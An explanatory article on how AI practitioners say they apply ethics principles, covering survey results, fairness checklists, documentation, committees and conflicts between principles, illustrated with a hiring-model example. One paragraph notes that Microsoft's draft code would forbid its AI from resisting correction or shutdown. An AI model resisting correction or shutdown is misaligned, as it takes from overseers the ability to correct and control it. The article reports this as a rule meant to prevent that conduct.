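# How AI practitioners say they apply ethics principles: guidelines, personal judgment, peer review and ethics committees

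## What are AI ethics principles, and who is supposed to apply them?

AI ethics principles are general commitments about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, such as treating people fairly, protecting their privacy, and making somebody answerable for what a system does. They state aims but leave open how to meet them. Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups have published many sets of principles, mostly since the middle of the 2010s. Few are legally binding, so their effect depends largely on AI practitioners, meaning anyone whose job is to research, design, build, test or manage AI systems.

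Microsoft first drafted its principles in 2016 and formally adopted six in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The six are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google and the software company SAP also published guidelines in 2018, according to Khan, Badshah and colleagues in *Ethics of AI* (2021), and others came from Amnesty International, the European Commission and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled in the Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set every other day. She said she skimmed each one and recognised some of the vocabulary, but had no way to tell how similar the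 documents were.

### The principles that recur

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) analysed 36 influential documents on AI principles and sorted 47 individual principles into eight themes. The shares below are the ones *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports for that review. The definitions are deliberately rough.

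| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | The system does not treat people worse because of race, sex or similar traits |
| Privacy | 97% | People keep some control over data about themselves |
| Accountability | 97% | Someone answers for what the system does |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | People can find out that a system is in use and why it gave a result |
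| Safety and security | 81% | The system works as intended and withstands attack |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | The people who build the system take care over it and over its effects |
| Human oversight | 69% | A person can review or overrule important decisions |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | The technology serves human well-being |

Much the same principles come up most often in academic writing on the subject. Khan and colleagues searched five digital libraries, narrowed 811 results to 27 studies, and counted how many discussed each principle. Transparency came up in 17, privacy in 16, accountability in 15 and fairness in 14. Safety came up in only 5, and solidarity and prosperity in one each.

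The near-unanimity in the table is partly due to broad categories. A document counts towards the fairness theme if it contains any of the principles that Fjeld and colleagues placed there, so two documents can both count while meaning quite different things. Baldwin and colleagues note that another review, by Attard-Frost and colleagues, counted fairness and accountability in only 20 of 47 guidelines and transparency in 14. Lists also group principles differently. Khan and colleagues treat explainability as separate from transparency, while Fjeld and colleagues combine them. The same few words appear nearly everywhere, but the organisations using them may not have agreed on anything specific.

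An invented example shows that a principle such as fairness can be interpreted in conflicting ways. Suppose an employer wants software to shortlist 70 job applicants. A hundred people apply from each of two ethnic groups, and 50 applicants from group A and 20 from group B are qualified. A program that lists every qualified applicant and nobody else sounds fair, but an applicant from A is then two and a half times as likely to make the list as an applicant from B. The developer could instead require equal rates and take 35 people from each group. That also sounds fair, but it means turning away 15 qualified people from A and listing 15 unqualified people from B.

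No program can satisfy both ideas of fairness with these applicants. A developer who reads "be fair" in a list of principles still has to choose one, or find someone with the authority to choose. The developer also has to decide what "qualified" means. If it means "resembles people whom past managers promoted", the data already contains any prejudice those managers had. And to check the selection rates, the developer needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, which is personal information that the privacy principle gives a reason not to collect.

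Khan and colleagues found that vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge are among the main obstacles reported in the literature. Vagueness is one suspected cause of the principle-practice gap, the difference between what an organisation's principles say and what its developers do. But vagueness is also useful, because a short list of broad aims can cover a chatbot, a medical scanner and a credit model, and can outlast the technology it was written for. Microsoft makes this argument for its own principles in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), crediting them with providing continuity from traditional machine learning to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

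All these principles address the people who build AI systems, but some companies also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that it uses in training to shape how its model Claude behaves, according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is also meant for models, and would forbid the company's AI from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) that the company will train its models on the finished version.

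### Who does what

AI development involves several jobs, and people in each job can influence some decisions but not others. The shortlisting software is a convenient example.

A requirements analyst writes down what the system must do before anyone builds it. If the employer wants similar selection rates for both groups, or an explanation for every rejected applicant, it is easiest to say so at this stage. Developers, who include software engineers, system architects and data scientists, then choose the data, the model and the score above which an applicant makes the list. They often have less control over the model than this suggests. Baldwin and colleagues, who surveyed 414 people in and around AI development in 2024, infer from the tools their respondents named that most teams use pre-trained models rather than building or training their own. A developer who rents a language model from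 another company can test its output and add checks around it, but had no say over what went into its training.

Testers, or quality assurance engineers, check how the system behaves before release and after changes. They can run applications that are identical except for names suggesting different ethnic groups, and compare the scores. Security and privacy staff decide who can read the applications, how long the company keeps them and how it protects them. Some large companies employ a red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 such operations in 2025.

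Managers control the budget, the deadline and usually the decision to release. An analyst's requirement or a tester's finding may have no effect if the manager will not delay the launch. But managers' power is also limited, especially in firms that build to order. One manager told Baldwin and colleagues that the company mostly builds what the client requires and has no control over how the client uses the product.

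AI researchers differ somewhat from other practitioners because their main output is papers, models and datasets, whether they work in a university or a company. The researcher who devised the ranking method in the shortlisting software may never have heard of the employer that uses it. Researchers choose what to study, what data to collect, what to release and what to disclose about the risks, but they have little power over what others do with their work after publication.

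There are also ethics teams, whose job is to get product teams to follow the company's principles. In industry, this work is usually called responsible AI. Ethics teams train colleagues, write guidance, answer questions and sometimes review products, but they seldom write the product's code. Few people do this work. Baldwin and colleagues recruited 195 developers and only 5 people who described themselves as AI ethicists or legal staff, though a sample of volunteers doesn't reliably show the proportions in the industry.

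At Microsoft, a Responsible AI Council led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott brings together vice presidents from every part of the business and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Leaders in each division put policy changes into effect, and "champions" in the product groups help their colleagues follow the rules day to day. A central Office of Responsible AI advises teams and oversees the highest-stakes uses of AI. By contrast, a manager at a company of fewer than five people said in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues that keeping everyone up to date was easy, for now.

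Baldwin and colleagues asked managers whose job it is to apply the principles, and let them choose more than one answer. Of the 61 who replied, 39 named the AI development team, 39 upper management, 26 an ethics committee, and 26 the legal and compliance staff. These answers could reflect healthy sharing of a task that no single role can do alone, or each group could believe that another is handling it. An earlier study by Pant and colleagues, which Baldwin and colleagues summarise, gives some support to the second reading. It found that practitioners often passed responsibility on to users or upper management when the boundaries between roles were unclear.

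### Guidelines, judgment, peer review and committees

A practitioner who has to decide how to apply a principle such as "be fair" can rely on written guidelines, their own judgment, their peers' opinions, or an ethics committee.

An institutional guideline is a written rule or policy of the practitioner's own employer or university on how AI work must be done. It is narrower than a principle, and it binds people through their employment, unlike a professional society's code or legislation such as the European Union's AI Act. One example is Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019 and was recently rebuilt. Some of its requirements apply to every AI model, platform service or application, while others apply only in certain situations. For instance, teams that build systems for open-ended conversation with a memory of past sessions must use techniques that prevent the system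 from behaving as if it were human. Engineers still have much to work out, but this requirement is more specific than a commitment to safety.

Practitioners use personal judgment when no rule settles the matter or when they do not know of one. It draws on experience, training and conscience. For example, a developer may notice that applicants' postcodes correlate closely with their ethnicity and have to decide whether to remove the postcodes from the data. Judgment is quick and can fit the case at hand, but other people usually cannot check it unless the developer writes down the reasoning.

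Peer review means assessment by people in the same line of work, and in AI the phrase covers three different practices. In review by colleagues, another engineer on the team reads the code, or another member of the laboratory reads the draft. The reviewer knows the project well and may share the team's deadline and blind spots. In company review, a firm checks its own researchers' papers before publication. Other researchers may take part, but so may managers and lawyers, who consider the firm's secrets and reputation as well as the science. AI conferences, the field's main outlet for research, also use peer review to choose which papers to accept. The reviewers are mostly volunteers from other institutions who judge submissions without knowing who wrote them. At some conferences, they can raise an ethics flag, a formal mark of ethical concern, which typically brings in more reviewers to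 examine that concern.

"Peer review" can mean different things to developers and researchers, which affects how to interpret the evidence. When Baldwin and colleagues asked developers whether their companies carried out ethics-related risk assessments, one replied only, "Peer reviews." The developer most likely meant that colleagues look over one another's work, but a researcher using the term could mean review by strangers who can reject a paper.

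An ethics committee is a standing group that reviews projects on ethical grounds. In universities, these committees traditionally protect people who take part in research. The American version is the institutional review board (IRB), which checks how researchers will treat participants before a study begins. The IRB at Baldwin and colleagues' university approved their survey. Participants read a consent form that explained the risks and their right to withdraw, and the researchers discarded two responses from people who had not given consent.

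A company, by contrast, creates its own ethics committee, chooses which projects the committee reviews, and decides whether its opinions are binding or only advisory. The committee usually considers the product and the people it may affect after release. Names vary, and some companies give the work to a permanent office. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme, for example, reviews cases in which foreseeable use or misuse of a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The shortlisting software would presumably qualify, since getting a job is a life opportunity. Microsoft reports more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026.

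Research and products therefore go through different reviews. A company researcher who runs an experiment on volunteers and writes it up may face an IRB, the company's internal reviewers and then a conference's reviewers. A developer at the same company who puts the same method into a product normally faces none of these reviews, and depends on colleagues, the company's guideline and any committee the company has chosen to set up.

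## What do practitioners say guides them?

In a survey by Baldwin and colleagues, almost equal numbers of AI researchers said they rely on their institution's guidelines and on their own judgment. Developers mostly described technical checks on data and models, while managers described guidelines, training and committees. Baldwin and colleagues asked people in different jobs different questions, which accounts for some of the difference between the groups.

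### The 2024 survey

Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 138 through online forums popular with programmers and AI developers, such as Reddit, Kaggle and Hugging Face. The Prolific participants had to work in a software-related industry, know common programming languages and use AI tools at least once a week. Prolific does not let researchers select people by job role, so respondents stated their own. Baldwin and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and revised it that December.

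People who answer surveys for money may rush or have a chatbot answer for them. The researchers discarded duplicates, responses that took less than three minutes, and 24 sets of answers that looked AI-written because of their length, vocabulary and sentence structure. They acknowledge that some AI-written answers may remain and that they may have excluded some real professionals. The consent form described a study of AI practices and did not mention ethics, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about the subject.

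Of the 414 respondents, only the 307 who had developed AI systems professionally answered the questions about how people in each role apply ethics principles. They included 142 developers, 62 managers, 39 requirements analysts, 22 researchers, 20 testers, 13 security and privacy specialists, and 3 ethicists or legal staff. The sample is therefore fairly large for developers, modest for managers and very small for the other roles.

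### What researchers rely on

The researchers could choose more than one answer. The table shows the published percentages as counts, each with a 95% interval calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| Answer | Researchers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidance they rely on* | | | |
| Institutional guidelines | 14 of 22 | 64% | 43% to 80% |
| Personal judgment | 13 of 22 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
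| Academic literature | 11 of 22 | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| *How they check their work* | | | |
| Peer review | 13 of 22 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
| Ethics committees | 12 of 22 | 55% | 35% to 73% |
| Internal audits | 12 of 22 | 55% | 35% to 73% |

With only 22 people, the intervals are wide. Even if Baldwin and colleagues had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, 14 out of 22 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from well under half to four fifths. They were volunteers, and the interval does not account for how volunteers differ from other researchers. Only one more person named guidelines than personal judgment, so the order of the answers is not meaningful. The numbers do support the conclusion that no single source of guidance dominates.

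At least five of the 22 researchers must have chosen both guidelines and judgment, since the two answers were chosen 27 times in total. That makes sense, because following a rule often takes judgment. For example, a researcher following a guideline to remove anything that identifies a person from a dataset may have to decide whether an unusual job title in a small town identifies someone.

The answers about checking cover only how researchers make sure that they keep to their ethics statements, the passages in research papers about possible harms and ethical issues. At least one respondent admitted to writing untrue ones. The 59% is therefore not the share of AI research that gets an ethical review. The answers also do not show which kind of peer review or ethics committee each researcher meant. A researcher who ticked both may have had two thorough independent reviews, or a quick read by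 a colleague and a form about consent.

Sixteen researchers also described how they try to avoid harming vulnerable or marginalised groups. Some examine their data or test the model. One wrote, "I always check other peoples work and see how they handle it." This is probably much of what relying on academic literature means in practice. Unlike a principle, an earlier paper on a similar dataset offers a worked example, but researchers who copy it also copy any mistakes. Another respondent thought it impossible to say that research has no negative effect on marginalised communities, and said their team prioritised feedback from those communities.

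### What developers and managers describe

Baldwin and colleagues asked developers which methods they use to reduce bias in algorithms. The most common answer was evaluating the model's results (60%), followed by using diverse and representative training data (49%), regular audits and testing (44%) and regular data cleaning (43%). Fewer developers chose peer review (which the questionnaire paired with collaborative development) or ethics impact assessments than chose these technical methods. Roughly 140 developers answered, so the uncertainty interval around the 60% figure is about 52% to 68%.

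Developers may have shown less support for peer review than researchers did because they were asked about bias, which they can partly measure. If a hiring program gives lower scores to applications with certain names, a test can quickly reveal it, whereas a colleague who reads the code may see nothing wrong. Peer review is better suited to questions that tests cannot answer, such as whether anyone should build the program at all. The survey results do not show how developers would have answered such a question.

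When asked how they bring ethics principles into their code, 115 developers answered in their own words, and 22 of them described steps in processing data. One makes sure the data is representative and uses resampling, which changes how often different groups appear in the training data. Others mentioned company guidelines, compulsory ethics courses and workshops. About 64% of the developers were at least moderately confident in their ethical decisions, and 12% had little or no confidence. When the researchers asked what would help the developers, the most popular choice was access to ethical guidelines and best practices (60%), followed by working with ethicists and legal experts (55%). Continuing education in AI ethics came last, at 39%.

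Of the 34 requirements analysts who answered, 19, a little over half, said they always or often include ethics principles in their requirements documents, and 8 said they rarely or never do. Twenty thought ethics requirements improve a project's outcome, while 10 thought they hinder it.

Sixty managers answered a different question, about what their company had done to promote AI ethics. Thirty-six (60%) said their company had put ethics guidelines in place, and the same number reported ethics training. Thirty-three (55%) said it had set up an ethics committee, 33 that it consulted outside experts, and 31 (about 52%) that it regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics principles. With 60 managers, the interval around the 60% figure is still wide, from about 47% to 71%.

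These figures show whether guidelines and committees exist, not whether people use them. A manager can truthfully report a guideline that the developers have never opened. The survey does not show how often this happens, because it did not match managers with developers from the same company. However, 60% of managers reported guidelines, while 60% of developers said that access to guidelines would help them, which suggests that some guidelines may go unused. Some of those developers presumably work for companies that have no guidelines, but others may have guidelines that are too vague to use or that they cannot find.

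The managers' views on responsibility raise a similar doubt about committees. As the previous section described, they mostly held the development team and upper management responsible. Only 26 named an ethics committee, although 33 had said that their company had one, so at least seven have a committee that they do not regard as mainly responsible. That may be sensible if the committee's job is to advise and the developers' job is to act on the advice. Asked how they promote and enforce the principles, about 30% of managers mentioned implementing guidelines, 21% communicating them and 21% educating staff. At least one mentioned "stringent measures" against those who fail to adopt them.

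The three ethicists rated their company's efforts to implement ethics principles lower than the managers did. One rated them extremely ineffective, and two rated them moderately effective. They said they evaluate systems for ethical problems at project milestones or after something has gone wrong, and none of them chose continuous evaluation or evaluation before deployment. Three people are too few to generalize from, but they are close to the work the managers were describing.

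### Who considers ethics more often

Baldwin and colleagues also asked everyone with development experience how often they consider ethics principles in their work. About 24% said always, 45% often, 10% rarely and 2% never. The researchers then looked for characteristics associated with reporting more frequent consideration of ethics principles.

Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how well they knew eight governance initiatives. These were laws and official frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also rated their familiarity with nine ethics principles. Nobody tested what they knew, so "knowledge" in these results means how well respondents thought they knew something.

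The main analysis covered 267 people in six groups of roles and used a mixed-effects model, a form of regression. Regression estimates the average difference in an outcome between people who differ in one respect and are alike in the others. A mixed-effects model also allows each job role its own typical level of the outcome, so that differences between managers and testers, for example, are not attributed to other factors.

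Among people with the same role, experience and familiarity with ethics principles, the model predicts a score 0.24 points higher on the five-point scale from never to always for each additional point of familiarity with governance initiatives. The predicted difference between no familiarity and the highest familiarity is about 0.95 points, or nearly the step from "sometimes" to "often". Familiarity with the principles themselves has a similar association, at 0.30 points for each point of familiarity.

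Years of experience made almost no difference. The researchers divided experience into four bands, from one or two years to more than ten, and each step up added only 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Experience was associated with greater familiarity with the principles only when the researchers left familiarity with governance initiatives out of the calculation. The result suggests that developers don't pick up the habit of considering ethics simply by staying in the job.

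Role accounted for 2.9% of the variation in how familiar people said they were with ethics principles, but for 15.5% of the variation in how often they said they consider them. Most of the variation in both cases is between people who have the same role. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that the norms of a role or organisation shape behaviour more than knowledge. That is plausible, but some jobs may also present more occasions to think about ethics. A manager who has to approve a new use of customer data faces an ethical question directly, while an engineer making the same system run faster may not. Six groups is also a small number for estimating how much roles differ.

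None of this shows that learning about regulation makes people consider ethics more. Each person answered all the questions at one sitting, so the survey can't be used to tell which came first. Developers may read about the AI Act because they already care about ethics. Companies in banking or medicine may require staff both to learn the rules and to document ethical issues, which would explain both answers. And some people rate themselves highly on everything, which is enough to make any two self-ratings rise together.

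For a second set of models, the researchers used LASSO, a method that starts with a long list of possible predictors and drops those that add little. In one model, a more positive view of AI regulation predicted considering ethics more often, and in another, considering ethics more often predicted a more positive view of regulation. Both describe the same association, and neither model shows what causes it. In a third, the use of Google Cloud's AI tools was among the strongest predictors of familiarity with governance initiatives, but this doesn't show that using the tools makes people more familiar with those initiatives.

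The researchers suggest that teaching practitioners about governance may increase their attention to ethics. Testing this would require an experiment, such as training a randomly chosen half of a company's teams and comparing what the two halves later do.

### What earlier surveys found

In 1996, long before the current AI guidelines existed, Pierce and Henry found that personal ethical principles, workplace ethics and formal codes of conduct all influence how software professionals behave (cited in *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view*, a review of 38 studies by Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024). The 22 researchers in 2024 named much the same mix of influences.

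Later surveys appear to disagree about whether written guidance matters. For *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, mostly in Finland and the United States. They expected the 106 companies that developed AI to be better versed in AI ethics than the rest, but the two groups gave very similar answers. They concluded that AI ethics guidelines had not had a notable effect on practice, and that companies treated AI as just another software feature. The inference is indirect because it relies on the lack of a difference between the two groups, but it fits the companies' other answers. Among those who answered a question on documentation, 26% said that theirs was scarce or did not exist.

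Three years later, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) asked 100 practitioners why they were aware of AI ethics, and let them tick several reasons. Workplace rules and policies were the most common answer. *Ethics in the Age of AI* reports this answer as 23% and calls it a majority, which is confusing because 23% is its share of all ticks (63 of 272). If nobody ticked the same reason twice, 63 of the 100 respondents chose workplace rules, compared with 54 for news and media and 49 for personal interest. Only two people mentioned university, and both wrote it in under "other".

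The two findings are compatible. Vakkuri and colleagues wrote about public guidelines, such as those of the European Union and the engineers' association IEEE, while Pant and colleagues asked about the respondents' own workplaces. An employer can discipline people who ignore its rules, which the IEEE usually cannot do. People can also be aware of ethics because of a workplace rule without following the rule. Of the 100 respondents, 71 had two years' experience or less, and people new to a job may have seen its rules more recently than others.

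The older survey's findings on responsibility are similar to what managers said in 2024. When Vakkuri and colleagues asked about liability, 39% of respondents skipped the question or said they did not know. Of those who answered a question about their own responsibility, 49% felt personally responsible for any harm their software caused. Yet 36% of those who answered another question thought it was enough to meet the mandatory standards, and that staying safe was then up to users.

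The surveys agree more closely that practitioners lack knowledge they could use. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries about the principles and obstacles identified in the earlier literature review led by Khan. Respondents most often confirmed lack of ethical knowledge as an obstacle (82%), followed by the absence of legal frameworks (70%). In the survey by Pant and colleagues, only 23% said that formal education or training had prepared them very or extremely well to build ethics into AI, and 17% said that it had not helped at all. These findings seem to conflict with the confidence of the developers in 2024, though confident people can also lack knowledge, particularly if nobody has ever checked their decisions.

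### The lead of privacy

Privacy is the principle that practitioners most often say they know. But the surveys measured different things, and its lead depends on the question.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Where privacy came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakkuri and colleagues | 249 people in 211 companies | Transparency, accountability, responsibility and predictability | Not included |
| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers | How important each principle is | Third, at 70% |
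| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners | Which principles they were aware of | First, with 64 ticks |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 307 people with AI development experience | Familiarity with each principle, and use in their work | First on both |

In the 2024 survey, 92% of people with development experience were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, compared with 89% for transparency and 88% for accountability. These gaps are small, but privacy was also the principle respondents most often considered in their work. Privacy had a larger lead in the survey by Pant and colleagues, where "reliability and safety" and "human-centred values" tied for second with 53 ticks each.

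Khan and colleagues found a different order because they asked about importance. Transparency came first, at 78%, and accountability second, at 72%. Among practitioners alone, privacy ranked behind six other principles, but it trailed five of them by only one or two votes. In a 2019 survey of AI experts by Rothenberger and colleagues, described in the 2024 review by Pant and colleagues, responsibility came first and privacy second. Practitioners may therefore know privacy best but not consider it the most important principle.

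One possible explanation is that privacy was a concern in computing long before the current wave of AI. Another, suggested by Baldwin and colleagues, is that it is more tangible for development teams than most other principles. A developer can encrypt a database or restrict who opens it, and can show that the work is finished. There is no equally standard procedure for respecting democracy and the rule of law, which came last for both familiarity and use. Even so, 26% of respondents in the survey by Pant and colleagues called privacy very challenging to follow, almost as many as the 27% who said so of human-centred values, the hardest principle on the list.

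Law probably matters too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives companies legal duties about personal data, and California has its own privacy law. When Baldwin and colleagues asked requirements analysts which principles they put first, 8 of 9 in Europe and 10 of 15 in North America chose privacy. Among the eight analysts from other regions, privacy came third, behind the prevention of harm and the principle of democracy and the rule of law. The groups are so small that the regional difference could be chance, and some countries outside Europe and North America also have strict privacy laws.

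## How does a company guideline reach a developer's daily work?

Developers seldom work directly from their company's ethics principles. To apply a principle such as fairness to a product, a large company typically writes a policy, turns it into requirements, tests the product against them, documents the results and asks someone to approve the launch. Different people carry out these steps, and each relies heavily on what the previous person wrote down. The table shows these steps for fairness in a hypothetical hiring model.

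| Step | Who usually acts | What they produce | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Executives | "We treat people fairly" | Any agreement on what "fairly" means |
| Policy | Ethics team and lawyers | A rule that hiring tools must not select one group at a much lower rate than another | The reasons for choosing this rule |
| Requirement | Requirements analyst or product manager | A ratio of selection rates of at least 0.80 | Concerns that do not fit into a number |
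| Test or checklist | Data scientists and testers | A measured ratio of 0.70 | Groups that nobody measured |
| Documentation | Developers | A record of the test and its result | Doubts, failed attempts and rejected alternatives |
| Launch approval | A manager, sometimes after a committee's review | A decision to release, delay or cancel | Whatever the documents leave out |

Small companies often merge or skip some of these steps. The same person may write the requirement, run the test and approve the launch, so less information is lost, but nobody else checks the work.

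### A hiring model that fails its test

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two ethnic groups, and the model selects 300 from group A (30%) and 210 from group B (21%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. The company's guideline requires at least 0.80, so the model fails. That threshold comes from a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978.

The guideline sets both the measure and the threshold, but the same model could pass a different test. Suppose 400 applicants in A and 280 in B are qualified, and the model selects only qualified people. That means it selects 75% of the qualified applicants in each group. A developer free to choose the measure after seeing the results could report a perfect ratio of 1.00. Fixing the measure in advance prevents this, but it also commits the company to one idea of fairness, even for jobs where another might suit better.

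The guideline does not specify which groups to compare. Suppose the team adjusts the model so that it selects 240 people from B, which brings the ratio to exactly 0.80. Each group contains 500 men and 500 women, and the model selects the following numbers of each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 of 500 (24%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Group B | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
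| Total | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) | 540 of 2,000 (27%) |

The model now passes the fairness check for ethnicity, and it selects men and women at the same rate overall. Yet a woman in group B is half as likely to be selected as a woman in group A. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that checking each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several.

The guideline also omits how many applicants the test needs. With only 100 people in each group, selection rates of 30% and 21% give a ratio of 0.70, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the model had no tendency to favour either group.

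The guideline also doesn't specify a remedy. Starting from the original result, the team could select 30 more people from B, select 38 fewer from A, or keep the total at 510 and move 17 places from A to B. These options disappoint different people and cost the employer different amounts. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids a US employer from carrying out any of them by setting a separate cut-off score for each ethnic group. The team could instead look for the cause in the training data, which might take months, or abandon the model.

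Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners struggled to choose performance measures, decide which demographic groups to focus on, and collect the data to compare them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In one of those studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones were appropriate, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information.

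A formal requirement does not solve this problem if nobody on the team knows how to meet it. The review includes a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these fields often required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise.

### What practitioners say about checklists

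A checklist can prompt a team to discuss such choices before building anything. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 practitioners, drafted a checklist, and revised it over two rounds of workshops in which participants marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes.

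Most participants had no formal process for fairness. Problems came up when engineers happened to notice them or when someone who cared about fairness kept raising it. One participant described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would harm their careers. Participants hoped a checklist would make fairness questions a normal part of the job. One explained that a busy team first drops whatever is not an official process.

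They also feared that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. One participant warned that teams could easily game any item with a numerical threshold. In the hiring example, a team could pass the 0.80 threshold by moving a few borderline applicants. The finished checklist therefore contains no thresholds. Teams using it define their own fairness criteria and examine the system for possible harms. Open questions like these are harder to game, but they leave the choice of measure to developers, who may answer badly. These practitioners still mostly preferred them to precise rules.

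Checklists have failed in other fields when their designers ignored how people work. Airlines seldom adapted the checklists that aircraft manufacturers wrote, and pilots missed critical actions by skipping or combining items they thought redundant. Madaio and colleagues therefore arranged their items by stage of development, so that teams could use them when they already paused. Some items remained difficult, such as monitoring fairness after launch. Participants typically said their teams monitored speed, revenue or user numbers instead, even when they had tested for fairness beforehand.

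Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own projects. Three had already used it. The participants mostly expected product or project managers to adapt it, because managers already handled other compliance work, although designers of such tools often have data scientists in mind. The managers would still need data scientists to tell them which items applied.

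Turning the items into tasks took more effort than participants expected. One item asks whom the system will give power to or take power from. One participant loved the question but predicted that colleagues would ask what they should do about it. The same participant proposed adding fairness to existing privacy reviews so that colleagues wouldn't have another form to fill in. That might get the work done, but it risks reducing fairness to what a privacy reviewer notices.

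Participants were also unsure who should decide that an item was complete, and several wondered whether someone should be responsible for approving it. One called creating the template "a gray zone" with no clear owner. Even so, they valued the conversations. A manager who had used a different checklist on health projects said their team discussed early on whether a model should include race or gender, and could refer back to that discussion when the question came up again.

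Both studies came largely from Microsoft researchers who had helped write the checklist, and most participants were imagining how they would use it. The researchers did not measure whether teams with the checklist built fairer products than teams without it.

### Documentation and internal policies

Whoever approves the launch usually sees documents about the system rather than its code. A common one is the model card, a short description of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where people should not use it. For the hiring model, a card might list a ratio of 0.81 but omit that the team tried four ways of grouping applicants and kept the one that passed.

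Missing records can also make honest results hard to interpret. In one field study in the review by Deng and colleagues, teams had not recorded how they chose their measures and the information they gave the model, so colleagues were unsure what the results meant. More recent studies describe staff who write such documents as part of their job, and some companies include documentation in performance targets. But practitioners report inconsistent standards between teams, unclear responsibility, and difficulty keeping up when models change quickly. If the company retrains its hiring model every month, a card written in January may describe a model no longer in use by March.

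Participants in the 2020 checklist study also had particular trouble documenting data from third parties and data they were not allowed to look at. A team that rents a language model for its hiring software has the same problem with the model's training data.

Whether any of this is compulsory depends on a company's internal policies. Deng and colleagues describe companies that have turned voluntary frameworks into mandatory checklists and internal audits, or added responsible AI criteria to their rules for buying software. In several interview studies, practitioners said they realised the subject mattered when their company introduced such a policy. A clear instruction from someone senior can have a similar effect. One participant in the 2020 study recalled a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics, and said "that was magic" because someone in authority had asked for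 it.

### When principles conflict

A developer can follow each principle separately and still find that two of them conflict. To study this, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 21 of its scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. CSIRO does research and builds systems for outside clients, so the interviews describe work between academic research and commercial product development.

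In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), each participant received a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in 10, contestability (people's ability to challenge a system's decision) in 8, and human-centred values in 3. Much of the agency's work concerns agriculture and the environment, where unfair treatment of individuals may arise less often than in hiring.

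Privacy often conflicted with accuracy. Participants could remove details that identify people, or use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person, but both can make a model less useful. One participant had avoided the problem by choosing data that raised no privacy concerns. Some genetics researchers had a better solution, federated learning, which trains a shared model while each institution keeps its own data. Privacy could also conflict with accountability, because finding out why a system failed may require information that a client refuses to share.

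Other conflicts involved reliability. One interviewee restricted the variation in the data to make a pattern easier to find, which can leave out people who differ from the majority. Another described choosing a slightly less accurate model because its predictions were easier to explain. In a second analysis of the interviews, *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that participants often settled such conflicts by choosing one principle over the others and seldom brought together the people affected to weigh the options.

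When a guideline lists eight principles without ranking them, it is understandable that developers resolve conflicts between them on their own. They have to finish the system and may not have the authority to call a meeting about the conflict. But this means an engineer can end up deciding how much accuracy to give up to protect a patient's privacy, and the finished product may show no sign that anyone made that decision.

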